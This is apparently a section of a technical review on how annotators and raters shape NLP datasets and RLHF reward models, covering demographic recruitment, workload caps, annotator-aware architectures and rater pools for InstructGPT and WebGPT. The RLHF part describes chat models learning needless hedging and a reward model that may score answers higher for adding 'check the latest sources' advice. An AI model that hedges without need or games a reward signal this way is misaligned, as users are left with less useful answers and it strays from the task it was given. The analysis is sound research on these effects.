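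*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing annotators' demographic groups did not improve predictions about individuals. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members. The study used toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators, with about 22 labels per person, and compared three models. The first learned each annotator's labelling separately, the second added a component for each annotator's demographic group, and the third used the same added component but assigned people to groups at random.

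The three models' F1 scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women's labels, and 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men's. None of the differences between the models was statistically significant, and the same was true for age, education and sexual orientation. Orlikowski and colleagues tested one characteristic at a time, so they could have missed effects that depend on a combination, such as gender and education.

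Their experiment doesn't show that demographic recruitment is useless, because all three models had already learned from each person's own labels, which a project doesn't have when it hires strangers. Groups can also differ on average even when membership is a poor predictor of how an individual will label. Suppose two equally large groups call 48% and 52% of comments toxic on average, and individual rates within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. Group membership then explains only 4% of the variance between people. But a project that hires from just one group will misestimate the overall rate by 2 points on average, however many people it hires.

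A 2-point bias from hiring in only one group matters more when the pool is large, because chance then shifts the average less. With 20 people chosen at random from both groups, chance would typically shift the average by 2.3 points, even if each person labelled an unlimited number of comments. With 500 people, the shift would be only about 0.5 points. Hiring more people therefore helps a small pool more than recruiting more widely does, while the reverse is true for a large pool.

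Even a pool with the right demographic mix may not reproduce another pool's results. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of a large international dataset into two equal groups, which had similar characteristics and had labelled the same comments. Only about half of the effects found in one group also appeared in the other. Some of this mismatch is due to their strict rule for counting an effect, since an effect close to the cut-off could pass in one group and fail in the other by chance.

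How much annotators valued protecting others from harm was the only characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves. This fits Sap's finding that beliefs matter more than race for some ratings, and suggests that projects should ask annotators about relevant attitudes as well as demographics. Projects could also recruit annotators for particular items. Maurer and colleagues recommend having many women of different backgrounds label comments with slurs aimed at women, while less controversial items may not need such a varied group.

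### Reweighting the pool a project already has

A project can give more weight to annotators from underrepresented groups instead of hiring more people. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted a survey method for this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. If two groups are equally common in the population but make up two-thirds and one-third of the pool, their weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Counting every label from the smaller group twice has the same effect.

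One study used 3,000 tweets and simulated annotators, half of whom were stricter than the other half about offensive language. Training on a pool with too many lenient annotators hardly changed the F1 score, but it made the model's probabilities a poorer match for the share of people who found a tweet offensive. F1, the usual score, can therefore miss the effect of an unbalanced pool. Duplicating the strict annotators' labels mostly corrected the probabilities, but it didn't help with hate speech in the full dataset, possibly because that label was rare.

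The two groups in the simulation differed in exactly the way the weights corrected for, but real demographic groups may not. Weighting also can't supply the views of an absent group, and it can make a pool's labels depend on very few people. If only one of 20 annotators belongs to a group that makes up half the population, that person's labels will count for half the dataset. The effective number of annotators will then be 3.8, the same as when one person did half the work.

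### Caps, records and monitoring

The most direct protection against concentration is to limit how many texts each person labels. Kern and colleagues hired 917 people for their study of screen layouts and gave nobody more than 50 tweets. They collected 44,900 sets of labels, almost as many as the 45,000 judgements Haber's team got from fourteen people. If ρ were 0.05 in both projects, Kern's labels would be equivalent to about 13,200 independent ones and Haber's to about 280. This calculation ignores the fact that several people judged each text.

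Low caps cost more because a project has to find and screen every additional worker. If finding one costs c and each label costs k, and every item gets one label, the workload that gives the most information for the money is

m = √( (c/k) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

Zhang's team spent about $43 on each suitable worker. At that cost, with labels at $0.33 each and a ρ of 0.05, the best workload is about 50 labels per person. A budget of $10,000 would then pay for 168 people and 8,400 labels, equivalent to about 2,430 independent ones. The same budget would buy 27,700 labels from 20 people, but they would be equivalent to only 395 independent ones. If each person also needed $105 of training, as Schmer-Galunder's raters did, the best workload would rise to about 92 labels.

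These figures again apply to estimating an average. For training, the extra 19,000 comments could help more than the variety of annotators, especially if the task is clear and people mostly agree. A low cap also gives annotators less chance to improve with practice. A low cap is easier to justify for writing tasks, where one person's phrases can spread through a dataset, and for subjective judgements, where ρ is likely to be high.

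A project that discovers the imbalance too late to set a cap can still reduce its effect. In the earlier example, where one of 20 people did half the work, discarding all but 263 of that person's 5,000 labels would raise the effective size from 75 to about 373 for a plain average. Weighting each annotator equally would have about the same effect without discarding any labels.

All these checks require a record of who produced each item. Random codes are enough for calculating workloads, estimating ρ and making annotator-disjoint splits, and they take up almost no storage. Publishing them with annotators' age, race or political views is riskier, because a combination of details could identify someone. Codes can also be wrong: Maurer and colleagues removed some that were linked to conflicting personal details and might have belonged to more than one person.

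Sadab and Sakhawat recommend starting with a small pilot in which everyone rates the same items, to see how much they differ before choosing the panel size. At the prices above, having 20 people label the same 50 comments would cost $330, plus $860 to find the people. Twenty raters would give a better estimate of ρ than three, though still a rough one. Labels can't be compared this way in a pilot for a writing task, but the pilot can reveal repeated phrases and formats.

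The project has to keep checking how the work is shared after recruitment, because a varied group can shrink to a small pool if most of them leave early. By tracking each person's share of the work, or the effective number of annotators, the project would notice this while there is still time to recruit more people. It can also run Geva's recommended test on new annotators, which means keeping some of their examples out of training. Pausing the busiest annotators will slow the project down, and they may also be its most accurate.

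## Do models that represent each annotator solve the problem?

An annotator-aware model uses a record of who produced each label to estimate how each person labels, so that "abusive" from a strict annotator can count differently from "abusive" from a lenient one. Some researchers build these models to predict each annotator's labels, because they regard the differences between people as information. Others want a shared model of the task without anyone's personal habits, and discard the annotator part after training. A model that does the first well may still fail at the second, because it could predict twenty annotators perfectly and still be no better than an ordinary model for a twenty-first.

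### How the designs separate annotators from the task

Suppose Mia and Leo have each labelled thousands of comments as abusive or acceptable. Mia is strict and Leo is lenient, so they disagree on a borderline comment, which Mia labels "abusive" and Leo labels "acceptable". An ordinary model trained on both labels would give the comment roughly a 50% probability of being abusive, but if only Mia had labelled it, the model would learn that it is abusive.

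*Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2017) introduced the crowd layer, the design closest to Dawid and Skene's method. A shared classifier reads the input and produces a list σ of class probabilities. Each annotator r has a matrix Wʳ that converts this list into scores, Wʳσ, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the label r would give. The loss for each item is the sum of −log p over everyone who labelled it, where p is the predicted probability of the label that annotator gave. Developers train the classifier and the matrices together, then use the classifier alone.

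The calculation is easier to follow with true confusion matrices, the version that a review, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), describes. Suppose Mia marks 95% of abusive comments and 40% of acceptable ones as abusive, while Leo marks 60% and 5%. If q is the classifier's probability that the comment is abusive, the predicted chances of an "abusive" label are

Mia: 0.95q + 0.40(1 − q)

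Leo: 0.60q + 0.05(1 − q)

With the labels they gave, the loss is lowest at q = 0.5. From that point, an "abusive" label from Leo would raise q about twice as strongly as one from Mia, because the label is stronger evidence from a lenient annotator. Unlike Dawid and Skene's original method, this works even if Mia and Leo never labelled the same comment, as long as they labelled similar ones, because the classifier uses the text to relate their labels.

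Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead gave their model a separate output for each annotator. A shared encoder turns the text into a vector, and a small layer for each annotator, called a head, predicts that person's label from the vector. The loss for a text is the sum of the errors of the heads whose annotators labelled it. Every example therefore trains the encoder, but each head learns only from its own annotator's labels. At test time, all the heads predict a label and the model outputs the majority label.

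As a simplified example, suppose the encoder gives the borderline comment a severity of 5, and the heads learn thresholds of 4 for Mia and 6 for Leo. If each head calculates the probability of "abusive" as 1 / (1 + e^−(severity − threshold)), the probability is 73% for Mia and 27% for Leo. The model represents what the annotators have in common in the encoder and their differences in the heads. But it has no output that is independent of the annotators, so its final label depends on which annotators' heads are included in the vote.

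In the design from *You Are What You Annotate*, the annotator is part of the input. Each person has a learned vector, the annotator embedding. A second vector, the annotation embedding, is the average of learned vectors for the labels that the person gave to other texts, so it reflects how often they use each label. The model adds one or both to its representation of the text, after multiplying them by a weight. For the annotator embedding Eₐ and the average word vector of the text Eₛ, the weight is

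α = (WₛEₛ) · (WₐEₐ)

where Wₛ and Wₐ are learned matrices. Because the weight depends on the text, an annotator's vector can have a large effect on one subject and almost none on another. A single classifier then predicts the label, and the loss is −log p(y | x, a) for the label y that annotator a gave to text x. In the example, Mia's vector could raise the severity by 1 and Leo's could lower it by 1. With a common threshold of 5, this again gives 73% and 27%, and leaving out the vectors gives 50%.

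*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user decide whose predicted labels count. Its model combines the text with an embedding of the annotator and embeddings of the annotator's characteristics, such as race, gender and politics. It is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the toxicity rating, from 0 to 4, that each annotator would give. The user then specifies the characteristics for each seat on a jury, normally of twelve. The software draws matching annotators from the dataset and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this many times with new draws and reports the median of these averages.

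Suppose the model predicts a rating of 2 from annotators like Mia and 0 from annotators like Leo, and an average above 1 counts as toxic. Eight jurors like Mia and four like Leo average 1.33, so the comment counts as toxic. With six of each, the average is exactly 1 and it doesn't. The software can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, which in this case is replacing two jurors like Mia with two like Leo.

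### Predicting annotators the model already knows

Annotator-aware models are better than ordinary classifiers at predicting the labels of people whose labels they have trained on. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each from a pool of 17,280 people. On new comments, an ordinary classifier's predictions were off by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model that used only the annotators' group characteristics was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. The ordinary classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators (off by 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), and the full model nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62).

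Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for Gordon and colleagues, who could analyse sixteen of them. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the training data, and 14% of their classifications differed from those of an ordinary classifier. Not all of that difference is due to the moderators' choices, because a jury with the same make-up as the original pool would also have disagreed with the classifier on some comments.

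The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition tested this kind of prediction on four datasets. It had two tasks, predicting each annotator's label and predicting the distribution of labels for each item (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Fifteen teams took part. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system, which had no separate component for each annotator. Sorensen and Choi put as many of a person's earlier labels as would fit into the prompt of a language model with 12 billion parameters, followed by the new item. They had also fine-tuned the model on prompts of this form, so that it learned to adapt to whoever's labels it was given.

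The table shows the error in predicting individual annotators' responses. For irony, this is the share of wrong labels, and for sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a fraction of the scale. The inference data come from VariErr, whose annotators could choose several labels, so the error counts each possible label separately.

| Dataset | Annotators | Always the most common label | Winning system | Without demographics | With only one earlier label |
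|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.321 |

A person's earlier labels were much more useful than their age, gender or nationality, which made a significant difference only for irony. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the second-placed system, which also relied on examples of each annotator's past labels. On the two datasets with four annotators, a smaller fine-tuned model beat both systems, with errors of 0.080 and 0.124. It was trained on every pairing of a text with an annotator and also used the annotators' written explanations, which most datasets lack.

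Irony was much harder. Only the winner did significantly better than the baseline of always choosing the most common label, and it lowered the error by less than 3 percentage points. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators was the reason, but that can't be the whole explanation, because four teams beat the baseline on the sarcasm data, which had even more annotators.

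### Who the models predict badly

Good average results can hide poor predictions for unusual annotators. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms, including a version of Mostafazadeh Davani's separate heads, on 46 datasets. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people labelled the same texts differently and how many texts the annotator had labelled. They then related both figures to the algorithms' errors on that annotator, comparing annotators only within the same dataset.

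Predictions were worse for people who disagreed more with others. Each standard deviation of disagreement raised the error by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the square of the scale's range, so on a scale from 1 to 5 the increase is 0.4 squared points. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

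This is a problem for anyone who hopes that annotator-aware models will protect minority opinions, though the disagreement score doesn't distinguish a consistent minority view from carelessness. An annotator who clicks at random and one who always applies an unusual rule can both have high scores. No model could predict the random labels, but a model with enough labels from the consistent annotator should be able to predict the others. The study can't show how much of the extra error came from each kind of annotator.

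Predictions were not significantly better for annotators who had supplied more labels. Each additional standard deviation of missing labels changed the error by only 0.001, and the confidence interval included zero. Lowmanstone and colleagues infer that people who withhold data from such systems probably wouldn't get much worse predictions, but they didn't test this by removing anyone's labels. Their analysis also gave more weight to annotators with more test labels, so people with very few labels had little influence on the result. Every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so the study didn't test predictions for people who had supplied no training labels.

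The number of labels per annotator did seem to matter in an earlier experiment by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, on Reddit posts labelled for six emotions. With all 82 annotators, separate heads did better than ordinary training on only two emotions, and some heads had no positive examples of an emotion to learn from. With only the 53 annotators who had given more than 1,000 labels, separate heads did better on four emotions, although most of the differences were within the variation between training runs.

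### Training a model to sound like one annotator

Chen and colleagues, whose work on recognising annotators from their explanations came up earlier, also tried to imitate those annotators. They first fine-tuned a separate small set of added parameters, called an adapter, on each person's labels and explanations. They then trained it further by contrast. For one item, let z⁺ be the target annotator's response and z⁻ another annotator's. The loss is

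−log s(β[r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)])

where s is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the contrast. The quantity r(z) is how much the log-probability of a response has risen since the contrast training began. Both values of r start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69, and the loss falls as the target's response gains on the other one.

The method treats the other annotator's response as less typical of the target, but not as wrong. In the inference data, both responses in each pair had the same label, so the model had to learn from the explanations. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter language model. For the "recognised" columns, another language model picked which of the four annotators' responses the output most resembled, so chance is 25%.

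| Method | Inference: correct label | Inference: recognised | Paraphrase: correct score | Paraphrase: recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompting method | 54.5% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning on one annotator | 63.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then contrast | 62.7% | 32.8% | 45.5% | 56.0% |

Contrast made the imitations easier to recognise but barely changed how often they matched the person's label. It could also exaggerate a person's habits, and Chen and colleagues warn that an imitation more recognisable than the real annotator would not be more authentic. The method therefore helps produce explanations in a particular person's manner, but it emphasises the personal quirks that a shared model would need to leave out.

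### Recovering the task from several people's labels

To test whether a model has learned the task rather than its annotators' habits, researchers need test labels that didn't come from those annotators. Rodrigues and Pereira had such labels. The second column of the table shows the results of combining the annotators' labels before training, by majority vote or by averaging. The third shows an older method that alternates between estimating the true labels and retraining the classifier. The last shows the results of training on the true labels.

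| Task | Combined labels | Older joint method | Crowd layer | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, simulated annotators (accuracy) | 71.4% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| Types of scene in photographs (accuracy) | 76.7% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Film ratings from reviews (variation explained) | 31.5% | 33.0% | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| Names in news text (F1) | 54.6 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 72.5 |

The crowd layer recovered between 44% and 66% of the performance lost by training on combined labels instead of true ones. Learning about the annotators and the task together worked better than running Dawid and Skene's method first and then training on its output, which gave 76.8% on the first task and 80.8% on the second. On the two image tasks, the older joint method did about as well as the crowd layer. On the film ratings, the best crowd layer used only one number per annotator, a constant amount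 by which that person rated high or low.

These results are good for the second purpose, but only on tasks with right answers. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested their approach on hate speech, using 27,665 posts labelled by 18 annotators. Separate heads raised the F1 score from 57.3 to 59.5. A separate model for each annotator scored only 53.5, probably because many annotators had too few labels to train one. But the score measured agreement with the majority vote of those same 18 people, so a higher score doesn't show that the model no longer reflected their shared outlook. Disagreement between the heads tracked disagreement between the annotators better than the usual measures of a model's confidence did. This result is more useful for moderation, because a platform could use disagreement between the heads to choose which posts to send to a person.

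Grouping annotators is a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster. It did better than majority voting and modelling every annotator individually, and it needed less computation. Clusters give each part of the model more labels to learn from, but in a pool of seven, a cluster might contain only one or two people.

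### People who were not in the training data

All these designs have difficulty with new annotators, who have no matrix, head or trained vector. *You Are What You Annotate* tested this on five datasets by training on 70% of the annotators and testing on the other 30%. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting individual labels. For known annotators, it shows the best result from three versions, which used the annotator embedding, the annotation embedding or both.

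| Dataset (annotators) | Known people: text only | Known people: best version | New people: text only | New people: annotator embedding | New people: annotation embedding | New people: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (819) | 75.1% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| Emotions (82) | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| Humour (1,059) | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 53.5% |
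| Inference (496) | 40.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment (1,481) | 47.1% | 64.6% | 43.9% | 40.8% | 37.0% | 37.9% |

The paper calls the loss of accuracy on unknown annotators minimal for most datasets, and on four of the five it was at most 1.5 percentage points compared with a text-only model. The embeddings had raised accuracy by 1.6 to 17.5 points for known annotators, but they gave no gain for unknown ones. On the sentiment dataset, where the embeddings had helped known annotators most, using the annotation embedding alone lowered accuracy for unknown annotators by 6.9 points. A developer who expects new annotators would do better to leave the embeddings out.

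On emotions, humour and inference, the text-only model was as accurate for new annotators as for known ones. These are judging tasks with at least 82 annotators. The result suggests that with a pool of that size, an ordinary model doesn't depend much on whose labels it has seen, but it provides little evidence about writing tasks or very small pools.

One way to handle a new annotator is to start from how their demographic groups tend to label. Liu and colleagues model each annotator's expected accuracy on toxic and on acceptable comments as a general average plus an effect for each of the annotator's groups and a personal effect. For a new annotator, the model has no personal estimate but can still use the group effects. Liu and colleagues suggest this use, but their experiments measured the accuracy of the resulting classifiers and did not test it on newcomers. Compared with modelling individuals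 only, adding group effects raised F1 from 0.839 to 0.842 for toxicity and from 0.851 to 0.862 for aggression.

In Gordon's results, using only annotators' group characteristics reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, about a third of the reduction that the full model achieved. This is a rough estimate of how much group information helps, and it may be too high for new annotators, because the groups-only model was trained on labels from the same people it was tested on.

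A better remedy is to ask the newcomer for some labels. Suppose a pool marks 50% of comments abusive on average, and a newcomer marks 14 of 20 randomly chosen comments, or 70%. The best estimate of their long-run rate lies between the two figures. The weight on the person's own rate is

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of labels and ρ is again the share of variation that comes from differences between annotators. With ρ = 0.05, twenty labels have a weight of 0.51, so the estimate is about 60%. Five labels would have a weight of only 0.21. This covers general strictness, and learning how someone's judgement changes with the subject would take more labels.

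Sorensen and Choi's approach suits new annotators best, because the prompt can hold anyone's labels and the model needs no retraining. Their prompts contained about 16 examples per person for irony and about 29 for sarcasm. The competition didn't test the approach on new annotators, since every annotator in its test sets was also in the training data. Chen and colleagues' method, by contrast, needs hundreds of responses and a separate adapter for each person. When they tried a single shared adapter that received only the annotator's code, it was much worse at telling the four people apart.

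### Views that nobody in the pool held

A short calculation shows why no annotator-aware model can correct a bias that everyone shares. In the earlier formula, a score is the true score tᵢ plus the annotator's bias bⱼ and a random slip. For any number c,

tᵢ + bⱼ = (tᵢ + c) + (bⱼ − c)

so the data fit equally well if every comment is one point more toxic and every annotator one point more lenient. The labels can show that Mia is stricter than Leo, but not which of them is closer to the truth, or to what most people think.

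Models avoid this ambiguity by relying on an assumption. Rodrigues and Pereira initialise each annotator's matrix so that it leaves the classifier's output unchanged, which amounts to assuming that annotators are mostly right. They found that a more flexible layer, with both a matrix and offsets for each annotator, began to lose the distinction between annotator and task. They also warn that the method fails if most annotators answer at random or try to mislead. If all the annotators misread the same dialect as offensive, the shared classifier, which developers keep, will learn the misreading.

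The model can also fail to separate an annotator's habits from the content of the comments. If Mia alone labelled the comments about religion, a high rate of "abusive" labels could mean that she is strict about religion or that those comments were more abusive. Giving each annotator a random mixture of topics prevents this problem, which no later change to the model can fix.

A jury is also limited to the annotators in the pool. The seven liberal or undeclared raters in Schmer-Galunder's project could form many different juries, but none would include a declared conservative. Gordon and colleagues' interface does not let users fill a seat from a group with too few annotators, and prompts them to collect more data.

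### Removing shortcuts without knowing who wrote what

The studies above trained models on people's judgements of existing material. Writing tasks are different because the writer's label is usually correct. The annotator described earlier, for example, used "in most cases" mainly in true statements. A crowd layer would have no wrong labels to correct, and the shared classifier would still learn to associate the phrase with true statements. Separate heads might confine this association to that writer's head, but the encoder is shared and the loss doesn't require them to.

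Another family of methods targets the clue itself and needs no record of who wrote each example. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, mentioned earlier, belongs to this family. In the general method, developers first train a model that sees only the hypothesis, so that it has to rely on clues. They then train the main model together with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label:

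p(y) ∝ p_clue(y) × p_main(y)

The loss applies to the combined prediction, and afterwards developers keep only the main model.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody" and the clue model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The untrained main model gives each label one third. If the answer is "contradiction", the combined prediction already gives it a probability of 0.9, so training raises the main model's score for that label only 15% as strongly as ordinary training would. If the answer is "entailment", training raises the score for that label about 1.4 times as strongly as ordinary training would. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the clue fails.

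This can work on clues that came from the instructions. An annotator-aware model can't separate those clues from the task because every writer shares them. But the method finds only clues available to the restricted model, so it would miss patterns that depend on both sentences. It can also weaken useful knowledge, since words such as "nobody" sometimes help show that two sentences conflict. It doesn't help with a strict judge either, because the judge's threshold is in the labels and not in a removable part of the text.

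| Source of the bias | Annotator-aware model | Training against a clue model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge's unusual threshold | Can separate it, if others judged similar items | No help |
| A threshold that all judges share | Can't detect it | No help |
| One writer's favourite phrase | May confine it to that writer's head | Can reduce it, if the clue model learns the phrase |
| A phrase copied from the instructions | Treats it as part of the task | Can reduce it, if the clue model learns the phrase |

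A project that has both writers and judges could combine the two kinds of method. Its test set should then come from new people who read different instructions, because a model that stops using the original annotators' shortcuts can score lower on their data even if it has become better at the task.

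## Human feedback for chat models: small rater pools and AI raters

Developers also train chat models on human judgements, and a few raters sometimes supply most of those judgements. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt, and their choices form the preference data. Developers use this data to train a reward model that scores new answers, then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly.

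### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard assumption that a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two scores. If y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the loss is

−log s(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where s is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

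The data record which answer the rater preferred but not why. In an example from the survey, someone asked who the South African president was. The rater rejected "Jacob Zuma" and preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is always good to check the latest sources. The rater probably chose it for the correct name, but a reward model could also learn that advice to check the answer raises the score. Only other comparisons can correct this, so it matters who made them.

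In the last stage, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model gives an answer with probability π₀(y | x), the ideal solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. The exponential can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose a model hedges on 30% of simple questions and τ is 0.2. When two answers are equally good, one rater picks the hedged one 80% of the time, while everyone else picks it half the time.

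| Share of comparisons by the rater who likes hedging | Comparisons won by the hedged answer | Difference in reward | Simple questions on which the trained model hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (one of 40 equal shares) | 50.75% | 0.03 | 33% |
| 10% | 53% | 0.12 | 44% |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 | 90% |

Real training does not reach the ideal solution, so the effect would probably be smaller. But one person's taste has little influence when forty people share the work equally, and a great deal when that person does half of it.

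InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, hedged too much. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how it answered a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin by saying that the outcome depended on many unpredictable factors, such as the cannonball's size and the pumpkin's material. The researchers had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", and they suspect that this led labellers to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned the same preference. If so, the preference came from the instructions rather than from any one labeller.

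### Two early pools

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They chose people who were good at recognising sensitive or harmful content and who agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. They kept the team small so they could communicate closely with contractors who did the work full-time.

The labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 prompts per person if they shared the work equally. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs, but they all reflect one person's view of one prompt. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by keeping each ranking's pairs together. To save money, they collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so the data contain little information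 about where labellers would have disagreed.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an earlier OpenAI model to answer questions by searching the web. Ten contractors from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI supplied about 6,200 demonstrations of the task and 21,500 comparisons of answers. The five busiest contractors provided around half of the data, so the 56 people were equivalent to at most about 18 contributing equally. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. If the five did half of each type of work, they each spent around 500 hours on it.

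### OpenAI's test on new labellers

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned preferences specific to the labellers they were trained on. They divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the training groups with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4) and those of the held-out group with 69.6% (±0.9). Guessing would give 50%, so the models' advantage over chance was about an eighth smaller on the held-out group.

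Each group was held out once, so differences in how predictable the labellers were should largely cancel out. This makes the result easier to interpret than those from tests that held out only some annotators. Pairs of training labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so a reward model could predict the choices of a labeller in its training data about as well as another labeller could, and those of a held-out labeller slightly less well.

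The researchers also hired a separate group of labellers who produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate as the training labellers did. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT was not "simply overfitting" to its training labellers' preferences.

This conclusion is reasonable for people similar to the original labellers, but neither test included anyone very different. In the first test, the held-out groups had passed the same screening and received the same training as everyone else. In the second test, the new labellers had not been through the screening, but they came from the same vendors. The training labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. A preference that the vendors' workers shared, or that they took from OpenAI's instructions, would therefore help the model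 in both tests.

The second test also used a comparison that was fairly easy to judge. The training labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 about 85% of the time, partly because GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all. People with quite different tastes in length or tone could still agree that an answer is better than text that ignores the question. Comparing two versions of InstructGPT, each trained on data from different labellers, would have been a more sensitive test.

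To compare WebGPT's answers with the most popular answers on Reddit, Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors and replaced the long instruction document with a few short questions. The new contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. This is encouraging, but the original contractors didn't make the same comparison, so we can't tell how much the original rules had influenced the model.

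### Why judging may leave fewer traces than writing

The 2.8-point fall is much smaller than the largest falls on written benchmarks, and close to the 3 to 5 points on Adversarial NLI. Some of the difference arises because labellers agree on only 73% of comparisons, so even a very good model can't score far above that and has less room to fall.

Judgements probably also carry less information about the rater than writing does. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and a full ranking of nine about 18, compared with hundreds for a paragraph of text. In preference data, the text usually comes from a model, so a reward model can't identify a rater by their prose. Comparisons also remove some differences in strictness between raters, because someone who thinks every answer is poor still has to say which is better.

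But InstructGPT's labellers also wrote demonstration answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers before training the reward model. The wording of the answers could affect the chat model directly, and the researchers did not test how much of that wording came from a few writers. The small fall applies only to the reward model's predictions.

### When raters disagree

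*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier finding that people often disagree about AI answers, mostly for reasons other than error. It covers two datasets with several ratings for each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Length was the most common cause of disagreement, a factor in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs examined and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts were a factor in about a fifth of the contested pairs examined in both datasets.

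Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on these data and tested whether the models could tell contested pairs from pairs on which raters agreed. A useful reward model would give two contested answers similar scores, and a clearly better answer a much higher score than the other. The table reports AUROC, the chance that a contested pair has a smaller gap in scores than an agreed pair. For the last two rows, it is the chance that the contested pair has a higher predicted level of disagreement. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

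| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Standard, trained on every rater's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Predicts an average and a spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicts the distribution of ratings | not tested | 0.648 |

The standard models did slightly worse than chance, so they were at least as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones. Two much larger public reward models also did no better than chance on MultiPref, at 0.494 and 0.400. A chat model trained on such scores will learn to give the answer that one group of raters likes, and will be rewarded as much for it as for an answer everyone likes.

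Training on every label did not help, even though the pairwise loss is lowest when two answers that split raters evenly have equal scores. The model still has to predict from the text that a new pair will divide people, and a single score gives it no separate way to represent this. For example, an answer that half the raters love and half hate has the same average score as one that everyone finds mediocre.

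The third model in the table represents each answer's reward as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For answers A and B, the difference between the rewards has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. Suppose A's average reward is 0.5 higher than B's. Half the raters will then prefer A, whatever the spread. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, only 2% will prefer B and nearly everyone else will call it a tie. If it is 1.5, a quarter will prefer B.

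Recognising disagreement did not make this model less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred (66.4% on MultiPref, against 66.3% for a standard model). But an AUROC of 0.6 is still low. Developers could use the model to find prompts that need more raters, but not to decide reliably whether a particular pair is contested.

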